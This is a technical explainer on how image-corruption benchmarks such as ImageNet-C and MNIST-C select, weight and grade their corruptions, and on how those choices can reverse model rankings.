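# How synthetic corruptions are chosen for image robustness benchmarks, and why no criterion is agreed

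## What a corruption benchmark measures and why the choice of corruptions matters

A corruption benchmark is a collection of test images deliberately damaged with noise, blur, fog and similar effects to measure how much accuracy a vision model loses on them. The models are mostly image classifiers, which give a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Today's classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from a large set of labelled photographs. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of undamaged test images, kept separate from that set, that it labels correctly. A model with high clean accuracy can still do badly on photographs taken in fog or through a dirty lens. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021), which covers 53 studies, reports that the loss on degraded images is often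 as much as 30 to 40%.

In robustness benchmarks, a corruption is an image transformation that changes how a picture looks but not its correct label, such as adding fog to a photo of a toucan. Most corruptions come in several severity levels, often five. Benchmark builders usually produce them by algorithm because, as Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) explain in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, naturally degraded photographs have to be found and then labelled, whereas an algorithm can degrade images that already have labels.

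The same algorithms can also be used in training. Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its images so that it learns to tolerate the alterations. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) call it an effective approach that works with any type of model in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. But a model trained on a benchmark's own fog will do well on that fog, and its score is then poor evidence of how it handles anything else. Drenkow and colleagues counted 18 studies that used corruptions in training, and in 10 of those the training corruptions appeared to match the test corruptions.

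### Average case and worst case

The usual definition of corruption robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let $f$ be a classifier, $D$ the distribution from which images $x$ and their labels $y$ come, and $C$ a set of corruptions, each of which turns an image $x$ into a damaged image $c(x)$. The corruption robustness of $f$ is

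$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

The inner probability is the model's accuracy on images that carry the corruption $c$. The expectation averages that accuracy over all of $C$, giving each corruption a weight $P_C(c)$ that approximates how often it occurs in the world. If $C$ is a list, and $A_c(f)$ stands for the accuracy under $c$, the definition is just a weighted sum:

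$$R(f) = \sum_{c \in C} P_C(c)\,A_c(f)$$

So a corruption that accounts for a fifth of the damaged images a system meets should account for a fifth of its score.

Robustness to adversarial examples is a different quantity. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, with a particular model in view, so that this model gets it wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the corresponding robustness as

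$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixel values and $b$ a small limit on its size. A minimum has replaced the average, and what counts is the most harmful alteration within the limit, however improbable. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a geometric version of the contrast. Take the set of all images that the model misclassifies. Corruption robustness is the chance that a randomly drawn corrupted image falls outside this set; adversarial robustness is the chance that a randomly drawn clean image lies more than a distance ε from its nearest point.

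A minimum does not depend on how often each alteration occurs. Once a researcher has chosen the limit $b$ and a distance measure, the set of permitted alterations is fully determined. However, ordinary damage often falls outside such limits (Drenkow and colleagues give salt-and-pepper noise as an example). An average is undefined until the researcher has chosen both the set $C$ and the weights.

### The missing frequencies

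Nobody has supplied either in full. The set $C$ has no obvious end: every blur has a continuous range of widths, and fog and camera shake can spoil the same photograph. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, who built a benchmark for video, wrote the real-world distribution of corruptions explicitly into their formula and then conceded that an exact evaluation is impossible. They estimated it from 12 types of corruption at five severities each. What a finite benchmark with $k$ corruptions computes is therefore

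$$\hat{R}(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,A_{c_i}(f), \qquad \text{usually with } w_i = \tfrac{1}{k}$$

in which a chosen list stands in for $C$ and chosen weights stand in for the frequencies.

Yi and colleagues tried to make their list more realistic. They included a smaller share of noise and blur than was customary in image benchmarks, added faults from video compression and transmission, and included rain because they considered it the most common bad weather. They still took an unweighted average over the 12 types, so their choice of types amounts to a guess about how often different corruptions occur. In the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, the true likelihood of a synthetic corruption was often unknown or unexamined, and the standard metrics treated all conditions as equally likely. Not much had changed by December 2025, when Siedel and colleagues gave uncertainty about how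 often corruptions occur as a reason to protect accuracy on clean images while training for robustness.

Partial measurements exist. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had crowdworkers label the flaws in 39,181 photographs that blind people had taken with a phone application to get help from sighted strangers. Blur affected 41.0% of the pictures, while only 5.6% were too dark, 5.3% were too bright, and 3.6% had a finger or some other object in the way. These frequencies are far from equal, but they come from one group of photographers, who could not check their own pictures. The frequencies would be different for a car camera, and would also depend on where the car is driven. Drenkow and colleagues note that snow is rare in Egypt or Florida. It therefore seems doubtful that a single $P_C$ exists rather than one for each use.

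The photographs of Chiu and colleagues also give reason to doubt that corruptions should be weighted by frequency. Crowdworkers found 14.8% of all the images too poor to recognise, but just over 40% of those with an obstruction or bad lighting. Weighting strictly by frequency would give obstruction less than a tenth of the weight of blur, although an obstructed picture is more likely than a blurred one to be unrecognisable. Drenkow and colleagues include how to account for likelihood, severity and the consequences of an error in their list of open questions about robustness.

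### How the list can decide the winner

An invented example shows how much a benchmark's results depend on which corruptions it includes. Suppose two models have the following error rates, in per cent, on a benchmark of four equally weighted corruptions.

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Model B | 45 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 37.5 |

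Model B wins by five points. Now the builder adds two more kinds of noise, and each model has the same error rate on them as on the first. Model A's average error falls to 35 and model B's rises to 40, so A wins by five points. The ranking reverses only because tripling the number of noise types raises the weight of noise from a quarter of the score to a half.

Let noise have weight $w$ and let the other three corruptions share the rest equally. Model A's average error then exceeds model B's by $15 - 40w$ points, which is zero at $w = 0.375$. Model A is the better choice for a user if noise makes up more than 37.5% of the corrupted images the user will see, and the worse choice below that share. Choosing between the models therefore requires an estimate of noise's share, which the missing frequencies would provide.

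Real corruptions come in families of this kind. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, found that models that resist one noise tend to resist the others. Their results also show that the ranking of two published training methods, AugMix and ANT, depends on which corruptions are tested. AugMix blends several altered versions of each training image, while ANT trains a network against noise optimised to be harmful. On a group of eight corruptions (noises, blurs and pixelation), ANT had the lower error, 60 against 66 on a scale where a baseline network scores 100. On a group of seven others, including weather and contrast, AugMix had the lower error, 65 against 68. ANT leads by roughly two points over all fifteen, but a benchmark that drew mainly on the group of seven would put AugMix first.

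Rankings outside vision also depend on the choice of tests. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a public ranking of 4,576 language models by their average score on six tests, two of which order the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96). When Sha and Zhao dropped one of these two tests, the leader fell to fourth place, though nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found similar sensitivity to the choice of tasks in several fields, including computer vision.

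### Four choices

Every corruption benchmark requires four decisions, which papers do not always distinguish: which corruptions to consider (the candidate pool), how strong to make them (the severities), how much each counts in the total (the weights), and how to choose among the candidates (the selection criterion).

Whatever criterion benchmark designers use, they can only select corruptions from the pool of candidates they start with. In their paper on natural distribution shifts, Laugros and colleagues started from 40 candidates and acknowledged that they could have used another list. They defended their list on the grounds that it includes most of what existing benchmarks contain. That is reasonable, but it means that later benchmarks can repeat a habit of the early ones without anyone reconsidering it.

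The choice of severity levels also affects what a benchmark measures. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that a severity of "3" can mean quite different amounts of damage for different corruptions, even within one benchmark. They compared two implementations of "Gaussian blur", one from a robustness benchmark and one from research on perceived image quality, and found that the five levels did not match. The levels can also leave gaps. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) measured visual change on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the defocus-blurred images in ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark, include none below 0.2 or above 0.8, so testing on them would not reveal that a model fails abruptly at 0.85. One remedy is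 to set severities using real images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, requires each level of synthetic rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather photographs on selected appearance statistics. This checks only appearance, so models might still rank differently in real rain.

Equal weights are the default, but others are possible. The mean corruption error divides a model's error on each corruption by a baseline model's error before averaging, which changes how much each corruption contributes. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, applies 42 corruptions at three strengths and seven transformations that have no strength levels. Because a mean can hide failures at particular severities, it also reports the largest drop that any of the 42 corruptions causes at low strength. This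 maximum needs no weights, but it depends on the list of corruptions as much as an average does, since adding one corruption can produce a larger drop.

Benchmark designers also have to decide whether to score accuracy under corruption on its own or relative to clean accuracy. Yi and colleagues (2021) found that a network called SlowFast was 54.3% accurate on corrupted video and a small residual network was 53.3% accurate. But SlowFast had the higher clean accuracy and retained 78.5% of it, while the smaller network retained 80.5%. Which network is more robust therefore depends on the question. A user who wants the most right answers would choose SlowFast, but a researcher studying what corruption does to a network might reasonably prefer the relative score.

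In the overlapping-score paper, Laugros and colleagues wrote of the benchmarks then in use that "no objective criterion is used to determine which corruptions should be included". Benchmark builders did have reasons for their choices, but the reasons differed, and they still do. Builders have picked corruptions because they are common, represent basic image-processing operations, matter to human perception, or are physically realistic. They have also picked corruptions that together span the range of spatial frequencies (from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail), that overlap little with one another, or that differ from those in an existing benchmark. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) chose the corruptions in *LAION-C* because models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

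These reasons can conflict over whether to include a particular corruption. Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a new corruption only if it overlaps with none already in the benchmark, meaning that robustness to one does not bring robustness to the other. *CrowdCC* keeps corruptions that rank models similarly, because they can arise at different stages of image capture and require different repairs. In a single average score, these similar corruptions would skew the result, as the extra noises did in the invented example. They do no harm when an engineer reads the results one corruption at a time, and they may help the engineer find which part of the camera to fix.

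## ImageNet-C: corruptions chosen because they are common

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, in the same paper as the definition of corruption robustness given above. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object categories, and applied fifteen types of corruption, each at five severities, so each photograph has 75 damaged versions. They chose these fifteen because such corruptions are "frequently encountered in natural images".

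### Fifteen corruptions and their everyday causes

The corruptions fall into four categories. The table gives the cause that Hendrycks and Dietterich name for each one, the average error of AlexNet (the 2012 network they use as a baseline), and the "corruption error" of ResNet-50 (a 2015 network). The corruption error is ResNet-50's error as a percentage of AlexNet's.

| Category | Corruption | Everyday cause | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 corruption error |
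|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6 | 80 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Light arrives in discrete units | 89.4 | 82 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3 | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | Camera out of focus | 82.0 | 75 |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | Frosted windows or panels | 82.6 | 89 |
| Blur | Motion blur | Camera moving quickly | 78.6 | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | Camera moving rapidly towards the object | 79.8 | 80 |
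| Weather | Snow | Snowfall that blocks the view | 86.7 | 78 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7 | 75 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog around the object | 81.9 | 66 |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5 | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's colour | 85.3 | 71 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | None given; it stretches or contracts small regions | 64.6 | 85 |
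| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | 71.8 | 77 |
| Digital | JPEG | Lossy compression | 60.7 | 77 |

Identifying a cause for a corruption shows that it can happen, but not how often. People take unfocused pictures every day, but few photograph things through frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite no survey of real photographs and don't estimate how frequent any of the fifteen corruptions is, although their own definition weights each corruption by its frequency, $P_C(c)$. Calling the corruptions "common" is their informed judgement, which seems reasonable for defocus and JPEG compression but hard to defend for elastic transformation. The list also leaves out some ordinary accidents, such as a finger over the lens, which Chiu and colleagues later found in photographs taken by blind people.

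The severity levels are not calibrated to real photographs either. Hendrycks and Dietterich use five levels because real corruptions vary in intensity, and they add random variation within a level where they can (every image gets its own fog cloud, for example). They describe the range as running from negligible to "pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, reuses the corruptions but leaves out severity 5 because the damage at that level often hides the object. A model's failure to find an object that people can't see either is weak evidence about its robustness.

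### The case for a fixed list

Before ImageNet-C, researchers chose their own corruptions. One group used impulse noise to break Google's image-recognition service, while another compared people with networks on Gaussian noise and blur. Researchers who choose their own tests can pick ones that suit their methods. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a standard set would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". They also expected that methods that did better on it would be more robust in general, because the corruptions are "diverse and numerous".

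The first argument is sound but limited. A fixed list stops researchers from picking their tests after they have seen the results, but it doesn't ensure that the builders picked well. If their choice happens to favour one kind of method, that method has an advantage in every paper that uses the benchmark.

Two failed experiments in the paper support the second argument. In one, Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising filter over the images before classifying them. ResNet-50's average score went from 76.7 to 82.1, where higher is worse. They attribute this to the filter also removing fine detail from images that had no noise, which hurt the score more than denoising the noisy images helped it. The filter might have seemed to work on a benchmark made up only of noise. In the other experiment, they trained ResNet-50 with a technique that uses noisy images to stabilise a network's predictions.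 The average score got worse at every setting they tried, and the network did no better even on types of noise it had not seen.

So a varied list can expose a narrow fix. It is a bigger step to say that a method which does well on all fifteen will do well on a sixteenth. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions, one per category, that researchers can use to tune a method without looking at the test set:

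- speckle noise, which tends to be stronger where the image is brighter;
- Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours;
- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens;
- saturation, which makes colours stronger or weaker, as photo editing does.

These corruptions are a limited test of generality, because at least the noise and the blur closely resemble corruptions already on the list. It would not be surprising if a model tuned against defocus blur also did well on Gaussian blur.

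Corruptions that look alike can still affect a network differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study in which training a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it handle other types, which is a reason to include several blurs. Laugros and colleagues later measured directly how far robustness to one corruption carries over to others, and judged ImageNet-C unbalanced.

Because the list of corruptions is public, researchers can also train on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions in their preprint, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. In the 2019 version, they discourage it and ask researchers who do it to say so. Researchers can follow such a rule only if they know what is in their training data, which became harder once they started collecting images from the web by the million.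 This problem motivated LAION-C.

### How the score weights the corruptions

Write $E_{s,c}^f$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) and its mean over the fifteen corruptions (mCE) are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{E_{1,c}^f + E_{2,c}^f + \cdots + E_{5,c}^f}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + \cdots + E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

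Both are usually written as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

The fifteen values for ResNet-50 in the table add up to 1,153, which gives an mCE of 76.9. The published figure is 76.7, and the difference comes from rounding in the individual values. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error recovers ResNet-50's actual error rates, so the same numbers also give approximate averages by category:

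| Category | Corruptions | ResNet-50 mean corruption error | ResNet-50 error (%) | AlexNet error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 81.7 | 73.6 | 90.1 |
| Blur | 4 | 80.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 |
| Weather | 4 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 77.0 |
| Digital | 4 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 70.6 |
| All | 15 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 78.9 |

Noise and blur make up seven of the fifteen equally weighted corruptions. ResNet-50 averages 81.0 on those seven and 73.3 on the other eight, so a benchmark with less noise and blur would have given it a lower, better score. But weighting the four categories equally changes little. ResNet-50's score becomes 77.2, and the seven networks in the paper's main table stay in the same order. All seven were trained only on clean images, and a network that did better on one category usually did better on the others.

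The number of corruptions of each type matters more for a method that targets one kind of damage. If a training method lowers the corruption error by 20 points on each of the three noise corruptions and has no other effect, the mCE falls by 4 points. The same reduction on fog alone lowers the mCE by 1.3 points, although nothing in the paper suggests that noise is three times as common as fog.

Dividing by AlexNet's error adds a second set of weights. If $a_c$ is AlexNet's average error on corruption $c$, and $E_c^f$ is the average error of $f$ on it, then

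$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \sum_c \frac{1}{15\,a_c}\,E_c^f$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error rate on each corruption by AlexNet's, because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet got 56.5% of the brightened images wrong and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. Across all the corruptions, noise gets about 17% of the weight instead of the 20% it would have in a plain average of error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong. Any baseline does yield a usable score, but different baselines yield different weights, and none of these weights depends on how often a corruption occurs.

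A second score, the relative mCE, measures how much a network loses compared with its own performance on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is again the mean over the fifteen corruptions, but its weights are much more uneven. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%; brightness raises it by 13.0 points and impulse noise by 48.8, so a point lost on brightness counts almost four times as much as a point lost on impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative error of 229 on JPEG compression, and that single corruption accounts for nearly half of the difference between its relative mCE of 117.9 and AlexNet's 100.

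ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had "barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the better mCE mostly reflected better clean accuracy. The uneven weights don't explain this result, since in a plain average over the fifteen corruptions, ResNet-50 lost about 37 points of accuracy and AlexNet about 35. The result depends on measuring the loss in points rather than as a share of clean accuracy. AlexNet kept roughly 37% of its 56.5% clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept roughly 51% of its 76.1%, so by that measure robustness had improved considerably in three years.

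### What happens when the images are saved

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the finished images as lightly compressed JPEG files, and they point out that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has some compression damage. If $J$ stands for that compression, a model tested on the downloaded files classifies $J(c(x))$ instead of the $c(x)$ in the definition. JPEG compression is itself one of the fifteen corruptions, so the other fourteen are all mixed with a little of it.

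*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares the released ImageNet-C files, which were compressed when saved, with images corrupted in memory by the same code. Models did significantly worse on the released files. Compression changes the look of white noise only subtly, but it lowered accuracy on several of the corruptions.

A researcher who downloads ImageNet-C and one who runs its code are therefore running different tests under the same name. The difference can also affect claims about training methods. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in various artistic styles, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. The 2019 comparison of files and memory confirms moderate improvements on all corruptions, "at least on the publicly released .jpeg files", so some of the benefit could be resistance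 to compression.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) deals with this by treating the two versions as separate tests. It has 20 effects, 18 with both "in memory" and "on disk" versions and two with only one version, for a total of 38 corruption types. Comparing the versions doesn't isolate the effect of JPEG compression, because the in-memory ones use new code written to run fast on graphics processors. A gap between the two could come from the compression or from small differences in how the new code draws fog, for example.

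Image size also matters. In the 2018 preprint, Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that results on corrupted 32 × 32 pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. The 2019 paper omits this warning and offers CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark that uses CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images. Different models may therefore do best on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, even when the corruptions have the same names.

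### How later benchmarks inherited and stretched the list

ImageNet-C was made for classifiers, but researchers have since applied its corruptions to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Bench-C in November 2025. *VLM-RobustBench* followed in March 2026, and in August *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) presented a benchmark for questions in chemistry and mathematics. The three benchmarks have very different lists of corruptions.

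| Benchmark | Transformations | Of which noise or blur | Strengths | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 7 | 5 | Frequently encountered |
| Bench-C | 19 | 9 | 5 | Follows ImageNet-C |
| *VLM-RobustBench* | 49 | 9 | 3 for 42 of them, 1 for the other 7 | Real-world degradation |
| BRUCE | 4 | 1 | 4 | Poor-quality images in real use |

Bench-C uses all 19 ImageNet-C corruption types, the original fifteen plus the four extras, so its test includes corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for tuning. Sui and colleagues sort them into five families, moving brightness out of "weather" and contrast out of "digital" into a new "photometric" group with saturation. This regrouping doesn't change the images, but it does change the weights when results are averaged by family. Noise and blur together make up nine of the 19 types, almost the same share as their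 seven of the original fifteen.

Sui and colleagues put their effort in Bench-C into selecting the questions. They started with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing tests, corrupted the images, and gave them to three small models. They favoured questions on which the models' answers kept changing as the corruption varied, and questions unlike those already chosen. This left 849 questions, or 80,655 combinations with the corruptions and severities. The selection makes differences between models easier to see, but an accuracy drop on Bench-C overstates the drop the same corruption would cause on an ordinary set of questions. Sui and colleagues accept this in a revised version of the paper, where they describe Bench-C as a diagnostic tool and list mixed distortions, camera artefacts and repeated compression among the things it does not cover.

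*VLM-RobustBench* keeps nearly all of ImageNet-C's corruption types, with salt-and-pepper noise in place of impulse noise, and sets new strengths for them. It adds rain, rotation, blocked regions, changes of resolution, watermarks, text printed over the image and a number of colour operations. Counting each strength separately, there are 133 configurations. The stated motivation is real-world degradation, but again no figures are given for how often each corruption occurs. Rain and watermarks fit that motivation well, while swapped colour channels and inverted colours seem less likely to occur by accident in everyday use.

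A small group of transformations caused the largest drops. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the image, "upsample" at high strength lowered the nine main models' scores by 26 to 34 percentage points. This resampling operation leaves interpolation artefacts and is not one of the original fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, although the related pixelation is. Elastic transformation came second, with drops of 23 to 29 points, and zoom blur third, with roughly 9 to 16. Both are in ImageNet-C. Strong JPEG compression, surely among the most common kinds of image damage on the internet, lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points and the InternVL models' by 0.6.

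The most common corruptions are thus not always the most harmful. Elastic transformation, the only corruption for which Hendrycks and Dietterich named no everyday cause, did far more damage than compression, which people encounter daily. A benchmark builder who wants to find weaknesses would keep it, but one who wants to predict failures in use would first have to find out whether anything in the world distorts images that way. Distortion from upsampling may occur in use, because software often resizes images before a model receives them, but how often it is as severe as in the benchmark is unknown.

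Severity was also a poor predictor of harm. The mildest setting of glass blur, another of the original fifteen, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, more than the stronger settings did. This may be because glass blur both displaces nearby pixels and smooths them. *VLM-RobustBench* lists only the width of the smoothing as a parameter, and a wider blur might partly hide the displacement.

Turning the image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1, more than nearly all of the other corruptions at full strength. Neither operation is in ImageNet-C, and they may not count as corruptions, because they can change the correct answer. Flipping a picture of a toucan doesn't change which bird it shows, but MMBench also has questions about spatial relations, and flipping moves the object at the top of a picture to the bottom. Inverting the colours can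 likewise change the answers to questions about colour. The benchmark keeps the original answer key, so some answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered image.

A longer list also changes what the mCE measures. On MMBench, *VLM-RobustBench* uses the model Gemma-3-12B as its baseline, and Qwen3-VL-30B gets the best mCE, 62.9. But Qwen's error on clean images is already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%). Many of the 133 configurations do almost no harm, so averaging over them largely reproduces the difference in clean accuracy. The score still reflects some difference in robustness, since InternVL3.5-8B makes 74% as many errors as Gemma on clean images but has an mCE of 81.2.

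Rehman and Shafique used only four transformations: Gaussian blur, low contrast, rotation and centre cropping. They note that such changes can distort diagrams and molecular structures, but give no rule for choosing these four over others. Omitting weather effects such as fog makes sense for chemistry questions, because they rarely affect images of printed molecules. Omitting noise and compression is harder to explain, because scanned and photographed pages suffer from both. For the models they accessed over the internet, Rehman and Shafique stored the corrupted images as lossless PNG files, which avoids the extra compression damage in ImageNet-C's files.

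Their results also show that a corruption test needs questions the models can answer. On one set of chemistry questions from an Indian entrance examination, no model got more than 22% right with clean images, and five of the seven did slightly better with corrupted ones. On an easier set, corruption lowered GPT-4.1's score from 85.1% to 80.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 58.5% to 43.6%. Some of the lost points reflect missing information rather than poor robustness, because the strongest crop removes 80% of the picture and can cut out a molecule near the edge that is needed to answer the question.

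## MNIST-C: corruptions picked from a pool of image-processing operations

A benchmark builder can start from the standard operations of image processing instead of everyday causes of corruption. An image is a signal, a function $x$ that gives each position $r$ a brightness or colour $x(r)$. Most corruptions are one of a few kinds of operation on that signal.

| Operation | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
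| Added noise | $x(r) + \eta(r)$ | Gaussian noise |
| Filter | $(x * k)(r)$, a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels | Defocus blur, motion blur |
| Geometric warp | $x(r + \tau(r))$ | Rotation, elastic transformation |
| Colour map | $g(x(r))$ | Brightness, contrast, inversion |
| Compression | No single formula; it discards detail | JPEG, rounding of pixel values |

Mu and Gilmer (2019) built *MNIST-C* from MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits that researchers often use to try out ideas quickly. They collected 31 corruptions from earlier work on robustness and image processing, then kept 15 and gave each a single strength.

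At least 18 of the 31 candidates came from ImageNet-C and its extras, but Mu and Gilmer kept only seven of those: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, brightness, fog and spatter. They added four geometric changes (shear, scaling, rotation and translation) and four corruptions that alter or cover the strokes: a dotted line, a zigzag, a vertical stripe in which black and white are swapped, and "Canny edges", the output of an edge-detection algorithm. They rejected defocus blur, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, among others.

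### Four principles and how they were checked

Mu and Gilmer chose the fifteen by four written principles.

| Principle | What it requires | How Mu and Gilmer checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-triviality | The corruption lowers the accuracy of various models | Measurement: they ran networks on the corrupted digits and tuned the strengths |
| Semantic invariance | A person still sees the same digit | Inspection: they looked at the images themselves |
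| Realism | A model could plausibly meet the corruption in the world | Argument: they assigned each corruption to the camera, the surroundings or a physical change |
| Breadth | The set covers many kinds of corruption without duplicates | Both: they compared how the corruptions look and how they affect networks |

Even the principles that rely on measurement leave a lot to judgement. Mu and Gilmer set no minimum loss of accuracy and no limit on how similar two corruptions can be before one is dropped, though Laugros and colleagues later proposed such a limit. They also don't explain which principle ruled out each rejected corruption. Another team could therefore apply the same principles to the same 31 corruptions and choose a different 15.

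Semantic invariance would have been the easiest principle to measure better. Mu and Gilmer print random samples of a network's errors and report that most are easy for a person to read. But they didn't test a group of readers, so they have no human score to support their statement that networks remain far below human performance on MNIST-C.

### What the networks got wrong

A simple convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters, labelled 99.22% of the clean digits correctly. Its published mean accuracy on MNIST-C is 91.21%, but that figure includes the clean images as a sixteenth test. Over the fifteen corruptions alone, the mean is 90.7%, so the error rate rose about twelvefold, from 0.8% on clean digits to 9.3% on corrupted ones.

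The table shows nine of the fifteen corruptions. The middle column is for the same network after training on the other 30 corruptions in the pool, and the last column gives the range for three networks trained on adversarial examples.

| Corruption | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on the other 30 (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.3 | 87.4 | 54–60 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 74.0 | 80–83 |
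| Stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 63–80 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 50–65 |
| Zigzag | 91.8 | 96.1 | 70–82 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 95.8 | 50–57 |
| Scaling | 96.0 | 85.4 | 86–92 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 95.0 | 10–45 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98 |

Translation and Canny edges account for 58% of the accuracy the ordinary network lost. On the other thirteen corruptions, its accuracy averaged 95.1%. The size of the overall drop also partly reflects how Mu and Gilmer tuned the corruption strengths so that networks would fail. The drop shows that they found settings at which a network misreads digits that people can still read, but it is weak evidence of how often a network would misread digits in ordinary use.

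The adversarially trained networks did worse, with published means of 78.9% to 81.1%. This was surprising because adversarial training had improved results on CIFAR-10-C. Mu and Gilmer attribute the difference to MNIST's pixels, nearly all of which are close to black or white. A network can resist small adversarial changes by treating everything below mid-grey as black and everything above it as white. Brightening the image can push the background across that threshold, and one of the three networks then scored 10.4%, about the same as random guessing. Photographs have many intermediate shades, so this thresholding should be much less useful on CIFAR-10.

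In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) confirmed the result with other networks. Adversarial training lowered mean accuracy on MNIST-C from 86.9% to 75.6% in one design and from 89.8% to 87.0% in another. It also lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. Thresholding therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the early success on CIFAR-10-C looks more like the exception.

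### Training on every corruption but one

Mu and Gilmer also tested breadth by training the simple network further on all but one of the 31 corruptions and measuring its accuracy on the one left out. Averaged over all 31 choices of the left-out corruption, this raised accuracy only from 90.4% to 91.7%. A network trained on all 31 reached 98.0%, so the corruptions were learnable.

The small gain on the left-out corruption after training on the other 30 is good evidence that the pool was not just variations on a few types. If it had been, training on those 30 would have given the network most of what it needed for the last one. The evidence is stronger because the training set included corruptions similar to some of those left out, such as speckle noise when shot noise was left out.

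The changes varied widely around that average, however. Among the selected fifteen, translation gained 31 points, while the stripe lost 16 and scaling lost 11. The fourteen other than translation lost 0.6 points on average. Translation evidently has a lot in common with something else in the pool, perhaps the other warps. Shot noise barely changed, but the network already got 98.3% of those images right, so we can infer little from this about whether shot noise is distinct.

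The less the corruptions in a benchmark overlap, the less reason there is to expect a good score on it to carry over to other corruptions. If learning 30 corruptions does little to help a network with a 31st, then learning MNIST-C's fifteen may not help it with a sixteenth.

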